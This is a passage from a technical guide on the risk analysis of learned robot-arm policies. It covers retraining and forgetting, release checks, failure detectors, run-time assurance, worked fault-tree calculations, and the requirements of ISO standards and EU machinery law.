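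| Training data | Success on all ten tasks | On the five targeted tasks | On the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no retraining | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| New recordings only | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| New recordings and old ones of the targeted tasks | 63.2% | 42.8% | 83.6% |
| New recordings and old ones of all ten tasks | 68.6% | 47.2% | 90.0% |
| New recordings and all the old data | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |

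Each row reports the best of several saved versions, so the results are optimistic for every method. Even so, training only on the new recordings reduced success to nearly zero on the tasks they were meant to improve, probably because the recordings start mid-task, at a difficult moment, and include few ordinary starts. Lowering the learning rate to a thousandth of its usual peak prevented this loss, but success on the targeted tasks rose only from 32.0 to 34.4 percent.

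*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on four sets of ten tasks, one task at a time. While learning a new task, each model also trained on 1,000 stored samples from each earlier task, about a fifth of that task's data. On average, π0's success rate on earlier tasks rose by 1.6 percentage points and GR00T's fell by 2.7. Smaller networks trained from scratch lost between 13 and 25 points.

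The results are compatible because forgetting was nearly absent only when stored samples were replayed. When the same study left them out on one set of tasks, π0 lost 70 points and GR00T lost 75. Pretrained models resist forgetting in that they need less old data. With only 2 percent of it, they lost 10 to 20 points, while the smaller networks lost 40 to 50. Karli and Fitzgerald's table also shows that the replayed data has to cover everything the policy should keep. When they replayed only the targeted tasks, success on the other five fell below that of the original policy.

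Lost skills can also return quickly. In tests with very few stored samples, π0 regained its best performance on a task with 6 to 11 percent of the training steps it first needed. This reduces the training needed to repair a bad update, but a robot already running that update still lacks the skill.

Both studies trained by imitation. Reinforcement learning may not require old data. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, used it to train a pretrained model on one task after another without any stored samples. Success on earlier tasks fell by 0.3 and 1.0 points in two sets of tasks and rose by 2.4 in a third. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the policy uses W₀ + BA. The policy forgot much more when they removed any one of LoRA, the pretrained model or training on the policy's own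 attempts. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, further imitation often reduced success to zero on tasks left out of the training, whereas reinforcement learning improved it.

LoRA can also help preserve what a model knew before it was trained to control a robot. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined LoRA with training data that describe the robot's movements in ordinary words. The resulting model kept over 85 percent of its original performance on questions about images.

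An installer should therefore ask the supplier how the policy was retrained and which old situations the data covered. Reinforcement learning seems to preserve old skills better, but it is also the method under which a policy switched from grasping to pushing. All these studies measure task completion, and a policy can still complete every task while moving in ways that the old fault tree does not cover.

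### Two runs of the same training

Retraining can change a policy even when the data and settings stay the same, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) examined four training runs of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on the same 200 demonstrations of putting a ball in a basket. In ten attempts each, the four versions got the arm moving 2, 3, 6 and 10 times, but their errors on 25 demonstrations kept out of the training differed by only about 1 percent.

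Those demonstrations could not reveal the problem because the person demonstrating always moved the arm. Recordings of good work at the invented arm's bench would likewise contain no strikes, so a policy that imitates them closely may still have a high P.

*TAVIS* (2026) trained π0 three times with the same set-up, and success on one task ranged from 51.0 to 89.6 percent. Three runs of one model in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) varied much less, averaging between 98.00 and 98.25 percent on a standard benchmark and between 64.3 and 65.0 percent on a harder one. These averages cover many tasks, so they may hide larger differences on individual tasks. Nobody can tell in advance how much a new policy will vary between training runs, so a measured failure probability applies only to the weights that were tested, even if the policy is retrained with the same set-up.

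### A release procedure

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that checks each retrained policy before adopting it. A language model plans the task and calls either scripted movements or the learned policy. The system first runs the new policy on trial, with the old one as a fallback. The new policy replaces the old one only if overall success has not dropped by more than a set margin, skills from earlier updates have not deteriorated by more than a separate margin, and the new policy can perform the skills it was meant to improve.

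In ten simulated tasks, the check rejected 5 of 12 new versions. The success rate averaged 73.8 percent, compared with 64.8 percent when the same system's policy never changed. Retraining on a fixed schedule without the check reached 65.8 percent, so most of the benefit came from choosing when to train and which versions to keep. In one task on a real robot, a version that Zhang and colleagues installed without the check succeeded in 20 percent of tests, half as often as the policy it replaced.

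Such a check finds common failures but would probably miss F. The trial period on the real robot lasted ten attempts, and the chance of seeing F in ten encounters is one in a thousand. The check also runs a policy that hasn't been tested enough, which is acceptable with cups and tape but not with a worker's hand at the bench. For the arm, the installer should use a dummy hand and a more thorough procedure.

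The installer first labels every probability in the tree with the test conditions and the version of the weights. Zhang and colleagues do something similar with their system's notes about its policy. A note might contain advice to use scripted motion for grasping a block because the policy kept dropping it. After an update, the system keeps such advice but marks it as unverified for the current version, so that later attempts can test it again. The old value of P can likewise stay on file to help plan the new tests, but it is not evidence about the new version.

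Next, the installer works out what is still valid:

| Part of the analysis | Still valid after retraining? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| P, the policy's own error | No | Count the new version's errors under each condition |
| M, the monitor misses the movement | Only for movements like those in the old tests | Test the monitor on the new version's errors |
| C, glare | Yes, glare is as frequent as before | See what the new version does with an unusable image |
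| S, the scanner fails | Yes | Make sure that its signal still comes early enough |
| B, the brake fails | Probably | Look for extra wear if the arm stops harder or more often |
| How often workers reach across the arm | Probably | Watch whether they behave differently around the new version |
| The list of minimal cut sets | Unknown | Search for new kinds of failure |

The old and new versions should then face the same situations. Research on model updates has a term for what to look for. A **negative flip**, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) explains, is a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) sorts pairs of robot runs in this way, although it compares one policy with and without a sudden change in the scene. Of one policy's 8,000 pairs, 4,594 were successes both times, 1,601 only without the change, 148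 only with it, and 1,657 neither time. Suppose a similar comparison of the arm's two versions, in 10,000 staged encounters, gives this result:

| | New version correct | New version errs |
|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 9,870 | 30 |
| Old version errs | 80 | 20 |

Errors have halved, from 100 to 50, but 30 of the new version's 50 errors are negative flips, which the old version did not make. These deserve the closest look because they may have a new cause. The same encounters can be used to retest the monitor. If it misses 1 of the 20 errors that both versions make and 19 of the 30 new ones, its miss rate is 40 percent, as in the earlier calculation. At one encounter every 30 seconds, 10,000 encounters take about three and a half days per version.

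Some flips happen without retraining. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested policies twice with the same weights and the same ball placements, and 17 of 56 successes became failures the second time. According to *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), random draws alone change the success rate of one version of GR00T N1.5 by 2 to 3 points on identical scenes. Testers should also run the old version twice and count the flips between the two runs. If there are about as many as between the old and new versions, the flips are not evidence of a regression.

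Errors that have not happened yet don't appear in any such table, so testers also need to compare how the two versions move. They can record top speed, force, path, duration and which objects the arm touches. A log of when the gripper closes would have shown the change from grasping to pushing within a few runs. Suppose that in one encounter in 100, the retrained arm moves too fast to stop in time, and that the hand is in the way in one in 100 of those encounters. A strike from this cause would happen once in 10,000 encounters on average, but testers would have a 95 percent chance of recording the excessive speed at least once in 300 encounters.

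Testers can use the training reward to decide what to record. If it favours speed, they should record stopping distances, and if it favours only the final position of an object, they should record how the object got there. Whenever the new version's behaviour falls outside the old range, the analyst asks whether the arm could now strike the worker without any of the listed cut sets occurring. If it could, the tree needs a new event, unless something outside the policy, such as a speed limit in the motor controller, prevents the strike.

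In the component fault tree, F becomes a second output of the policy's component, and the installer connects this output to the new OR gate. If the revised risk is above the limit, the old version of the policy stays in use.

### Inferring the tree from failure records

Redrawing a fault tree takes expert time, so researchers have tried to derive trees from failure records with software. *Fault Trees from Data* (Linard, Bucur and Stoelinga, 2019) uses a table in which each row is an observation and the columns show which basic events occurred and whether the top event did. The program starts with two trees, one that joins all the basic events with an AND gate and one that joins them with an OR gate. It makes random changes, such as moving an event or switching a gate's type, and keeps the trees that classify the most rows correctly. After many rounds, the best trees were right more than 99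 percent of the time, and the method still worked when some records were faulty.

In *Automatic inference of fault tree models via multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (2022), Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and colleagues also select for small trees, and can select for agreement with the minimal cut sets in the data. Their program recovered suitable trees in six case studies from the literature. The data must contain every combination of basic events and no errors. The arm's five events have 32 combinations, and all five should occur together about once in 200 trillion encounters. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues generated their data by computer, with each basic event occurring half the time in their main example. An installer would similarly have to generate data by switching parts off in a simulator.

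Both methods work only if someone has already named the basic events. Suppose the arm's records have columns for P, M, C, S and B but none for F. A strike caused by F then looks like a strike in which nothing failed. A tree without F still classifies 99.99 percent of the encounters correctly, so no other tree could score much higher in Linard and colleagues' program.

The effect on the cut sets would be worse. To extract them, the software takes the strike with the fewest failures and lists those failures as a minimal cut set. It then deletes every other strike that includes all of those failures, and repeats the process with the strikes that remain. If a strike has no recorded failures, its cut set is empty. Every other strike includes the empty set, so a single unexplained strike would cause the software to delete all the others and list none of the real cut sets. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues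 advise extracting cut sets only from data guaranteed to be free of errors.

Failure records are more useful for checking a tree than for replacing the analyst. If the arm strikes the dummy hand and none of the tree's cut sets has occurred, then the tree is incomplete or the records are wrong. Once the analyst has named F and added a column for it to the records, software can help to place it in the tree. *Data-Driven Inference of Fault Tree Models Exploiting Symmetry and Modularisation* describes a method that groups cut sets that share basic events, infers a tree for each group and joins the trees with an OR gate. The arm's four original cut sets form one group and {F} forms another, so the old part of the tree would not have to change.

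Linard and colleagues expect learned trees to adapt when a system changes, as long as sensors still monitor all its components. The trees can adapt to a new kind of policy failure only after someone has defined the failure and made sure the robot records it.

### Policies that learn during use

The release procedure assumes that the weights stay fixed between releases, but some researchers want robots to keep learning as they work. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes adjusting vision-language-action models while they are in use, and notes that most work so far has used reinforcement learning only during training.

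If the weights change after every encounter, no version lasts long enough for anyone to test it, and a running count of errors mixes many policies. Suppose the arm's policy errs in 0.5 percent of 9,000 encounters, then learns something harmful and errs in 5 percent of the next 1,000. The total is 95 errors in 10,000 encounters, slightly better than the original 1 percent, although the current policy is five times as bad as the original. Counting only recent encounters would reveal the change sooner, but a few hundred encounters can't show that a failure such as F is absent.

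The best solution is to separate learning from use. Zhang and colleagues' system learns from its own work, but its regular policy changes only after a new version passes the check. The arm could run with fixed weights during the day and record its encounters, while a copy of the policy trains on the recordings. The copy would then go through the same release procedure as any other new version. Because each version needs several days of testing, the installer might release updates monthly but not nightly.

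If a developer insists on continuous learning, the analyst can still use the worst case, in which both networks always fail, as an upper bound of 1,010 strikes per million encounters. This bound holds only if something outside the policy limits the arm's speed. Without such a limit, the policy could learn to move too fast in any encounter, and the tree would provide no upper bound on the risk. Any legal rules for machines that change their own behaviour are a separate matter.

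## Monitoring the policy and limiting the harm it can cause

A learned policy's failure rate is hard to measure, and new gloves or an update can change it. An installer can make the robot safe enough even if the policy fails every time. They can also watch for signs of trouble while the robot works, and slow or stop it when the risk rises.

### Assuming that the policy always fails

For the invented arm, the first approach means changing one number in the fault tree. If P is 1, the arm moves into occupied space in every encounter, and a strike follows whenever nothing stops it. The monitor fails to ask for a stop with probability 0.05095, so the risk is

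0.05095 × 0.001 + 0.00001 = 0.000061,

or 6.1 in 100,000. Nobody has to test the policy to get this figure. But it still depends on M, which can change with the policy. Setting M to 1 as well gives the familiar worst case of 1,010 strikes per million encounters, or about 1 in 1,000. That is all the scanner and the brake guarantee, and it holds however often the two networks fail together.

At 25,000 encounters a year, the two bounds allow about 1.5 and 25 strikes a year at one bench, compared with 0.04 by the original calculation. Nobody would accept 25 strikes a year. The assumption is also extreme, since workers would switch off an arm that steered towards them every time. Its use is in showing how much better the protective functions need to be:

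| Protective functions | Strikes per million encounters if both networks always fail |
|---|---|
| One scanner, one brake | 1,010 |
| Two scanners of the same model, with a β of 5 percent | 61 |
| Two scanners that fail independently | 11 |

With two independent scanners, the brake accounts for 10 of the remaining 11 strikes, so a third scanner would be a waste of money.

All these bounds also need a speed limit enforced outside the policy, since the retrained arm moved too fast for the scanner and the brake to stop it in time. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a hand 10 centimetres away, the limit *v* has to satisfy

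0.1*v* + *v*²/5 ≤ 0.10,

which gives 50 centimetres a second. If the hand moves towards the arm at 25 centimetres a second during the stop, the limit falls to about 29. Rewarding slow movement in training doesn't count as a limit, because the policy might not have learned it.

If the speed limiter itself fails in one encounter in 10,000, the bound with both networks failing rises from 1,010 to 1,110 strikes per million encounters. The limiter is well worth having for the retrained policy. It reduces strikes caused by movements too fast to stop from 100 per million encounters to 0.01, and total strikes from 101 to about 1.3.

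### Pairing the policy with a simpler controller

Lui Sha proposed a similar arrangement for conventional software in 2001. In his Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple one that engineers can verify stands by. The simple controller takes over before the system leaves the region where that controller can still keep it safe. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The arm's scanner and brake are a basic version in which the simple controller can only stop the arm.

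*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars. A neural network drives the car, while a conventional program looks for obstacles in the lidar data. Mathematical analysis shows that this program detects every obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program's settings. For example, if *k* were 0.01 and *b* were 10 centimetres, the program would be certain to detect a 50-centimetre obstacle up to 40 metres away. The car must therefore drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. If the network misses an obstacle that the program has detected, the car brakes to a standstill.

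The program can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so the car also brakes for harmless objects beside its path. *Synergistic Simplex* adds two-way communication between the safety layer and the driving software. When the safety layer detects an obstacle that the software missed, it sends the obstacle's position to the software, which plans again. The car brakes only if the new plan also fails the safety check. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action is always safe, provided that the check never approves an unsafe action and that a safe fallback always exists.

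In the other direction, the safety layer uses the network's lane detection to decide which obstacles matter. Safety engineers normally forbid this, because a verified component should not depend on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues work out when it is acceptable with a probabilistic model of how faults spread. They draw each function of the driving software as a node, with an arrow to every function that depends on it, and give each arrow a probability that a fault spreads along it. Whether the safety layer may use a function depends on how it is connected to the obstacle detector:

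- *No path of arrows connects them.* Lane detection is an example, and the safety layer may use it.
- *The detector depends on the function.* The safety layer may not use it, because a single fault could then disable both the detector and its backup. For the invented arm, this would be like having the scanner use the camera's images. Glare would disable everything except the brake, which nobody would trigger, and the risk would be about 1,000 strikes per million encounters.
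- *The function depends on the detector.* Using it would create a loop, which the model can't represent, so Bansal and colleagues exclude this case.

Let *l* be the probability that a lane detection fault leads directly to unsafe driving, *o* the same probability for an obstacle detection fault that nothing catches, and *s* the probability that a lane detection fault also misleads the safety layer. The model then gives these probabilities of unsafe driving:

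| Design | Only obstacle detection is faulty | Both are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | *o* | *l* + *o* − *lo* |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | *l* |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | *l* + *os*(1 − *l*) |

Using lane detection therefore adds no risk as long as lane detection works. When both are faulty, it does add risk, which Bansal and colleagues call marginal, but the amount depends on the three probabilities. With invented values of 0.3 for *l*, 0.9 for *o* and 0.5 for *s*, the last column is 0.93, 0.30 and 0.615, so the risk in this case is about twice that of Perception Simplex. If *s* were 1, the safety layer would not help when both are faulty.

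How often both are faulty also matters. In this model, two functions count as independent if neither feeds the other, even if both use the same images. In the experiments, one network performed both lane detection and obstacle detection from the same camera and lidar data, so they could fail together, much as the arm's policy and monitor do. A developer should measure how often that happens before letting the safety layer rely on lane detection.

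### What the protection costs

Bansal and colleagues tested the designs in a driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design had ten runs with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten with it in the next lane:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes |
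|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Perception Simplex prevented every collision, but it also stopped nine times out of ten for an obstacle that was not in the way. Using lane information reduced these unnecessary stops to three times out of ten, though the completed trips still took over 40 percent longer than without protection. Bansal and colleagues tested the link to the driving software in another simulator because their first network could not accept instructions about obstacles. In that simulator, the car planned around the obstacle and reached its goal in 29 of 39 runs.

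Ten runs without a collision could easily happen even if the true collision rate were 20 percent, so the case for safety depends on the proof. The proof assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles don't move, although obstacles moving away from the car are no problem. It would not cover a worker's hand reaching towards a robot arm. Assuming perfect sensors and brakes means setting S and B to zero, so an installer needs a fault tree to account for those failures.

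### Robots that cannot simply stop

The proof also requires a safe action in every situation. For the arm, stopping is safe unless it is already pressing a hand against the bench. A drone can't safely switch off its rotors in the air, and a two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors may fall on someone. The drone has to make a controlled landing instead, and the legged robot has to sit down. Both fallbacks need working sensors and motors, so they add basic events to the fault tree.

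If nobody can specify a safe movement by hand, developers may train a policy to produce one. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) did this for a robot that learned by trial and error to plug in a USB connector without damaging the motherboard. One network estimates the risk of each proposed movement and how uncertain that estimate is. If either is too high, a recovery policy trained on 200 recordings of people steering the robot out of risky situations takes over.

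With *SEVI*, the robot averaged 15 unsafe events, such as pressing too hard, over a three-hour training session, compared with 35 with an older recovery method and 56 with no recovery policy. The final success rate was 83 percent with *SEVI* and 71 percent without a recovery policy. However, Shithil and Liu stress that their method can't guarantee zero violations, because both the risk estimate and the recovery policy are learned. An analyst who sets all learned events to 1 can't count on either for protection and needs a conventional safeguard, such as a force limit in the motor controller.

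### Checking each image against the training data

The second way to deal with an uncertain policy is to update the risk estimate while the robot runs. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues at the University of Hull propose a method for this in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025). They tested it on a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow one driven by a person. Each follower reads speed limit signs with a neural network and uses a technique called SafeML to check whether the reading is trustworthy.

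1. *Read the sign.* Suppose the network classifies an image as a 60 km/h sign.
2. *Compare the image with the training data.* The software compares it with training images of 60 km/h signs, since the network's answer is all it has to go on. For each colour channel (red, green and blue), it calculates the **Wasserstein distance**, which is the smallest average distance that the values in one set must move to match those in the other. If three pixels have brightness 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the training pixels have 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the values must move by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.3.
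3. *Calculate a p-value.* Some distance is normal, so the software draws many random samples from the available data, a procedure called bootstrapping, and measures their distances too. The p-value is the share of samples that are at least as far from the training data as the new image. If 2 samples out of 1,000 are, the p-value is 0.002.
4. *Decide whether to trust the reading.* The software flags the image as unreliable if the smallest of the three p-values is 0.01 or less. One unusual colour channel is therefore enough. (A sentence below the formula says that all three must deviate, which contradicts it.)
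5. *Combine the evidence.* A Bayesian network takes in the flag, the speed limit, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensor readings. It gives a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".
6. *Change mode.* If critical failure is the most probable state, the vehicle stops relying on the signs and uses a simpler form of cruise control.

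In one test, the vehicle was driving at a safe distance and below the speed limit that its sign-recognition network had read. A flag from SafeML lowered the Bayesian network's probability of "fully safe" from 42 to 2 percent and raised that of critical failure from 4 to 54 percent. SafeML flagged, for example, an 80 km/h sign that the sign-recognition network had read as 120. Without SafeML, the vehicle could misread a sign, drive too fast and still be rated fully safe.

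Arshadizadeh and colleagues mainly examined images that the network had misread, so they report no overall rates of missed errors and false alarms. Without those rates, an analyst could not take a value for M from the study. They mention that some errors went undetected, and their results include a false alarm for a correctly read 80 km/h sign. The p-value is also not the probability that the network is wrong, because the network may read an unusual image correctly and misread an ordinary one.

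The published histograms suggest that SafeML compares how often each brightness occurs, regardless of where in the image. At the arm's bench, glare would change the brightness values a lot, but a black glove covering 2 percent of the image would hardly change them. The check might therefore detect C but few of the errors counted under P.

A threshold of 0.01 in three channels should flag between 1 and 3 percent of ordinary images by chance, depending on how strongly the channels are related. That is tolerable for a vehicle that passes a sign every few minutes. But if the arm's camera took 20 unrelated images a second, it would trigger a false alarm every two to five seconds. Consecutive real images are similar, so false alarms would come in bursts, but the installer would still need a rule that combines images over time.

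### What a warning tells the installer

To see what a warning is worth, recall the encounters in which the worker's hand is hard to see. They make up 5 percent of the total, and the risk in them is 103 strikes per million, compared with 1.07 in ordinary encounters. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of these unusual encounters and 2 percent of the ordinary ones. Bayes' rule then gives:

| | Share of all encounters | Strikes per million such encounters |
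|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5.9% | 70 |
| Not flagged | 94.1% | 2.2 |

If the arm waits whenever the detector flags an encounter, and moves again only after the hand has left, the overall risk falls from 6.2 to 2.0 strikes per million encounters. At 100 encounters a day, the arm would wait about six times a day, two of them unnecessarily. About half of the remaining risk comes from the 1 percent of encounters that are unusual but not flagged. The installer can also keep the worst-case bound of 1,010 per million, because it doesn't depend on the detector.

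### Regenerating the tree when the software changes

A warning changes the probabilities in a tree but not its structure. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) presents SAFT-GT, a set of tools that rebuilds the tree when a robot's software changes. It works with ROS 2, a widely used framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages.

After a change, the tools record which programs send messages to which others and which software libraries the programs use. They look up security vulnerabilities in those libraries and generate an attack tree for each vulnerable component. Then they attach the attack trees to handmade fault trees at points a safety expert has marked, such as "messages get lost". Finally, another program calculates the mean time until the top event.

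To do this, the program needs a rate for each attack. Pekaric and colleagues start from a public estimate *p* of the probability that somebody will exploit the vulnerability, which they apply to a period of 30 days. The rate per day is then

λ = −ln(1 − *p*) / 30.

A vulnerability with a *p* of 0.1, for example, has a rate of 0.0035 per day. Attacks don't happen at random, as failures of worn parts do, so Pekaric and colleagues use the results only to compare versions of a system. A shorter mean time to failure means a higher risk, although one passage in the paper mistakenly reverses this relationship.

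A test of the tools on a laboratory drone with 21 programs found 77 relevant vulnerabilities. A handmade fault tree for injury to a person grew from 33 nodes to 1,845. The process took about 15 minutes, most of it spent searching the vulnerability database and listing the libraries. Calculating the result took less than four seconds per tree. Six of seven experts at a workshop considered the approach relevant, but only one rated it applicable overall, and the others were neutral.

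Fifteen minutes is too long to react to a hand on the bench but short enough to check every software update. But a retrained policy may use the same libraries and exchange the same messages as before. SAFT-GT would then generate the same tree even if the new policy moved the robot too fast to stop in time, so the tools can't replace comparing the old and new behaviour.

### How many failures detectors miss

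Many recent detectors are designed for vision-language-action models. *ReAP*, by Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), has two parts, either of which can raise an alarm. One estimates from the current camera images whether the task is going wrong. The other predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its next movements, and estimates the risk in that scene.

Liu and colleagues tested *ReAP* on two policies, OpenVLA and π0, with 150 simulated runs each. These are the results at one threshold setting for one of three training runs:

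| | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with an alarm | 62 of 75 (83%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Successful runs with a false alarm | 21 of 75 (28%) | 3 of 90 (3%) |
| Failures missed by both parts | 13 | 9 |
| Expected number if the parts missed failures independently | 6.8 | 3.9 |

The last row follows from Liu and colleagues' counts. With OpenVLA, one part missed 30 of the 75 failures and the other missed 17. If these misses were independent, both parts would be expected to miss the same failure 30 × 17 / 75, or 6.8, times. This happened about twice as often. The parts share much of their network, and some failures are probably hard for both to detect. Multiplying their miss rates would have overstated *ReAP*'s reliability.

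If the arm's monitor missed 17 percent of dangerous movements instead of 5 percent, the risk of a strike would rise from 1.61 to 2.8 in a million. This is only an illustration, because the simulated failures were unfinished household tasks, not movements towards a hand. A false alarm rate of 28 percent would stop the arm about every 17 minutes in an eight-hour day with 100 encounters. Workers might switch off such a monitor, so the fault tree would need an event for that.

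An alarm also has to come early enough. An older method, FIPER, classified OpenVLA's runs slightly more accurately than *ReAP*. But when FIPER detected a failure, its alarm came on average almost half a run after the failure had begun, according to a language model's approximate timings. If the failure were a strike, an alarm that late would count as a miss. *ReAP*'s alarms came slightly before the failure on average.

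Detectors tend to do worse in unfamiliar situations. Liu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without a false alarm, on which a coin toss would score 50 percent. *ReAP* scored 77 percent on OpenVLA's tasks, but 68 percent on tasks left out of its training. Shithil and Liu's risk estimator detected 82 percent of failures at the USB task in familiar conditions and 57 percent after they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. If the arm's detector flagged 57 percent of the unusual encounters instead of 80 percent, the risk would rise from 2.0 to 3.2 in a million.

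Developers often use **conformal prediction** to set the alarm threshold. In a simple version, they record the highest risk score in each of many successful runs and choose a threshold that only, say, 5 percent of those scores exceed. A new successful run should then have at most about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. As *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes, this holds only if the new runs are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of situations. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore limits its guarantee to successful runs in familiar conditions. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors more reliable when the images or instructions change.

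Such a guarantee limits false alarms, but a fault tree needs a limit on missed failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a calibration method that tests both limits and counts an alarm that comes after the failure as a miss. To support a miss rate of 5 percent, the arm's monitor would again have to be tested on about 60 of the policy's own errors and raise an alarm in time for every one.

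### What safety standards ask

Robot safety standards have traditionally relied on protective functions outside the main controller. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, requires functions such as stopping and speed monitoring to meet a set level of reliability. It specifies this reliability using the performance levels of ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. Level d, the default in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, requires an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

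The invented scanner, with one failure in 10,000 hours, would fall far short of level d. If it barely met level d and were tested every 20 hours, S would be 0.00001. The bound with both networks always failing would then drop from 1,010 to 20 strikes per million encounters, so good conventional hardware makes it more practical to assume the worst about the policy. Showing the same reliability for the monitor by testing alone would take about 3 million hours, or 340 years, without a failure. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, gives guidance rather than requirements.

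### What EU law asks

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to a webinar announcement from the Swedish research institute RISE. As adopted in 2023, it requires machines that change their own behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space and to let people correct them at any time. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the machine may not change its settings in a hazardous way, even while learning. The machine must also record data about safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for a year.

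The regulation has stricter rules for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An independent body has to assess them before sale. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* points out that the regulation also covers software sold as a safety component. If the arm's monitor kept learning at the bench, it would clearly fall under the stricter rules. Whether a monitor with frozen weights counts as "self-evolving" is less clear. A manufacturer can avoid the question by not claiming the monitor as a safety function, but then has to show that the arm is safe with M set to 1.

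In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act. Machinery had been due to come directly under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, the amendment moves machinery to a different section of the Act, so manufacturers should not need a separate AI Act assessment. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead.

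In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explained shortly before the amendment was final. Where no suitable standard exists yet, the firm advises them to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) argues that this leaves workers without firm protection for two years, because standards can't create rights that the law doesn't guarantee. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and keeps no record of why. The regulation's recording requirement would help, but perhaps only if the braking system counts as self-evolving. The paper also warns that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking.

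Retraining can also have legal consequences. Under the Machinery Regulation, a digital change after sale can be a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard that calls for additional protection. Whoever makes such a change for business purposes takes on the manufacturer's duties. An installer who retrained the arm to work faster, and then needed a speed limiter to keep it safe, could take on these duties.

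## Choosing another risk model when a fault tree does not fit

The fault tree for the invented robot arm treats every event as yes-or-no, leaves out the order of events, has no loops, and assumes that every strike begins with a failure. A real robot can violate any of these assumptions. For each one, there is an alternative model that does not need it, but that model usually requires more data or more work.

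### When the order of failures matters

Suppose the arm has a spare scanner and a relay that switches to it when the main scanner fails. If the relay fails first, the spare never takes over, but if it fails after switching, no harm follows. An AND gate over "the relay fails" and "the main scanner fails" treats both cases as dangerous.

A **dynamic fault tree** adds gates that take account of time. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe three:

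- A *priority gate* gives an output only if its inputs fail in order from left to right.
- A *spare gate* replaces a failed part with the next available spare and gives an output when none is left. A dormancy factor between 0 and 1 states how fast a spare ages while it waits. A spare tyre, for example, wears more slowly than one on the road.
- A *dependency gate* makes several events happen as soon as a trigger event does.

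If the relay and both scanners each fail 0.0001 times per hour and are tested every 20 hours, the probability that the relay and the main scanner have both failed by the end of that interval is 4 in a million. The relay fails first in half of these cases, so a priority gate that requires this order gives 2 in a million. A spare gate over the two scanners gives 4 in a million if the spare fails at its full rate while waiting, 2.2 in a million if it fails at a tenth of that rate (a dormancy factor of 0.1), and 2 in a million if it can't fail while waiting.

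Analysts don't always need the new gates. In a tree without repairs, OR gates can replace a dependency gate, which is how the arm's tree treats glare. In a simple case, a carefully worded event can also replace a priority gate. For example, the water heater's tree has an event for the relief valve having jammed "by the time" the thermostat sticks, so the event itself specifies the order.

A dynamic tree has cut sequences instead of cut sets. For the scanners, these are ⟨relay, main⟩, ⟨main, spare⟩ and ⟨spare, main⟩. To calculate a probability, software can convert the tree into a chain of states, each recording which parts have failed and, where it matters, in what order. An example with three events in Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey has 16 states. If every order mattered, five events would give 326 states and ten would give almost ten million, although software can merge states that lead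 to the same outcome.

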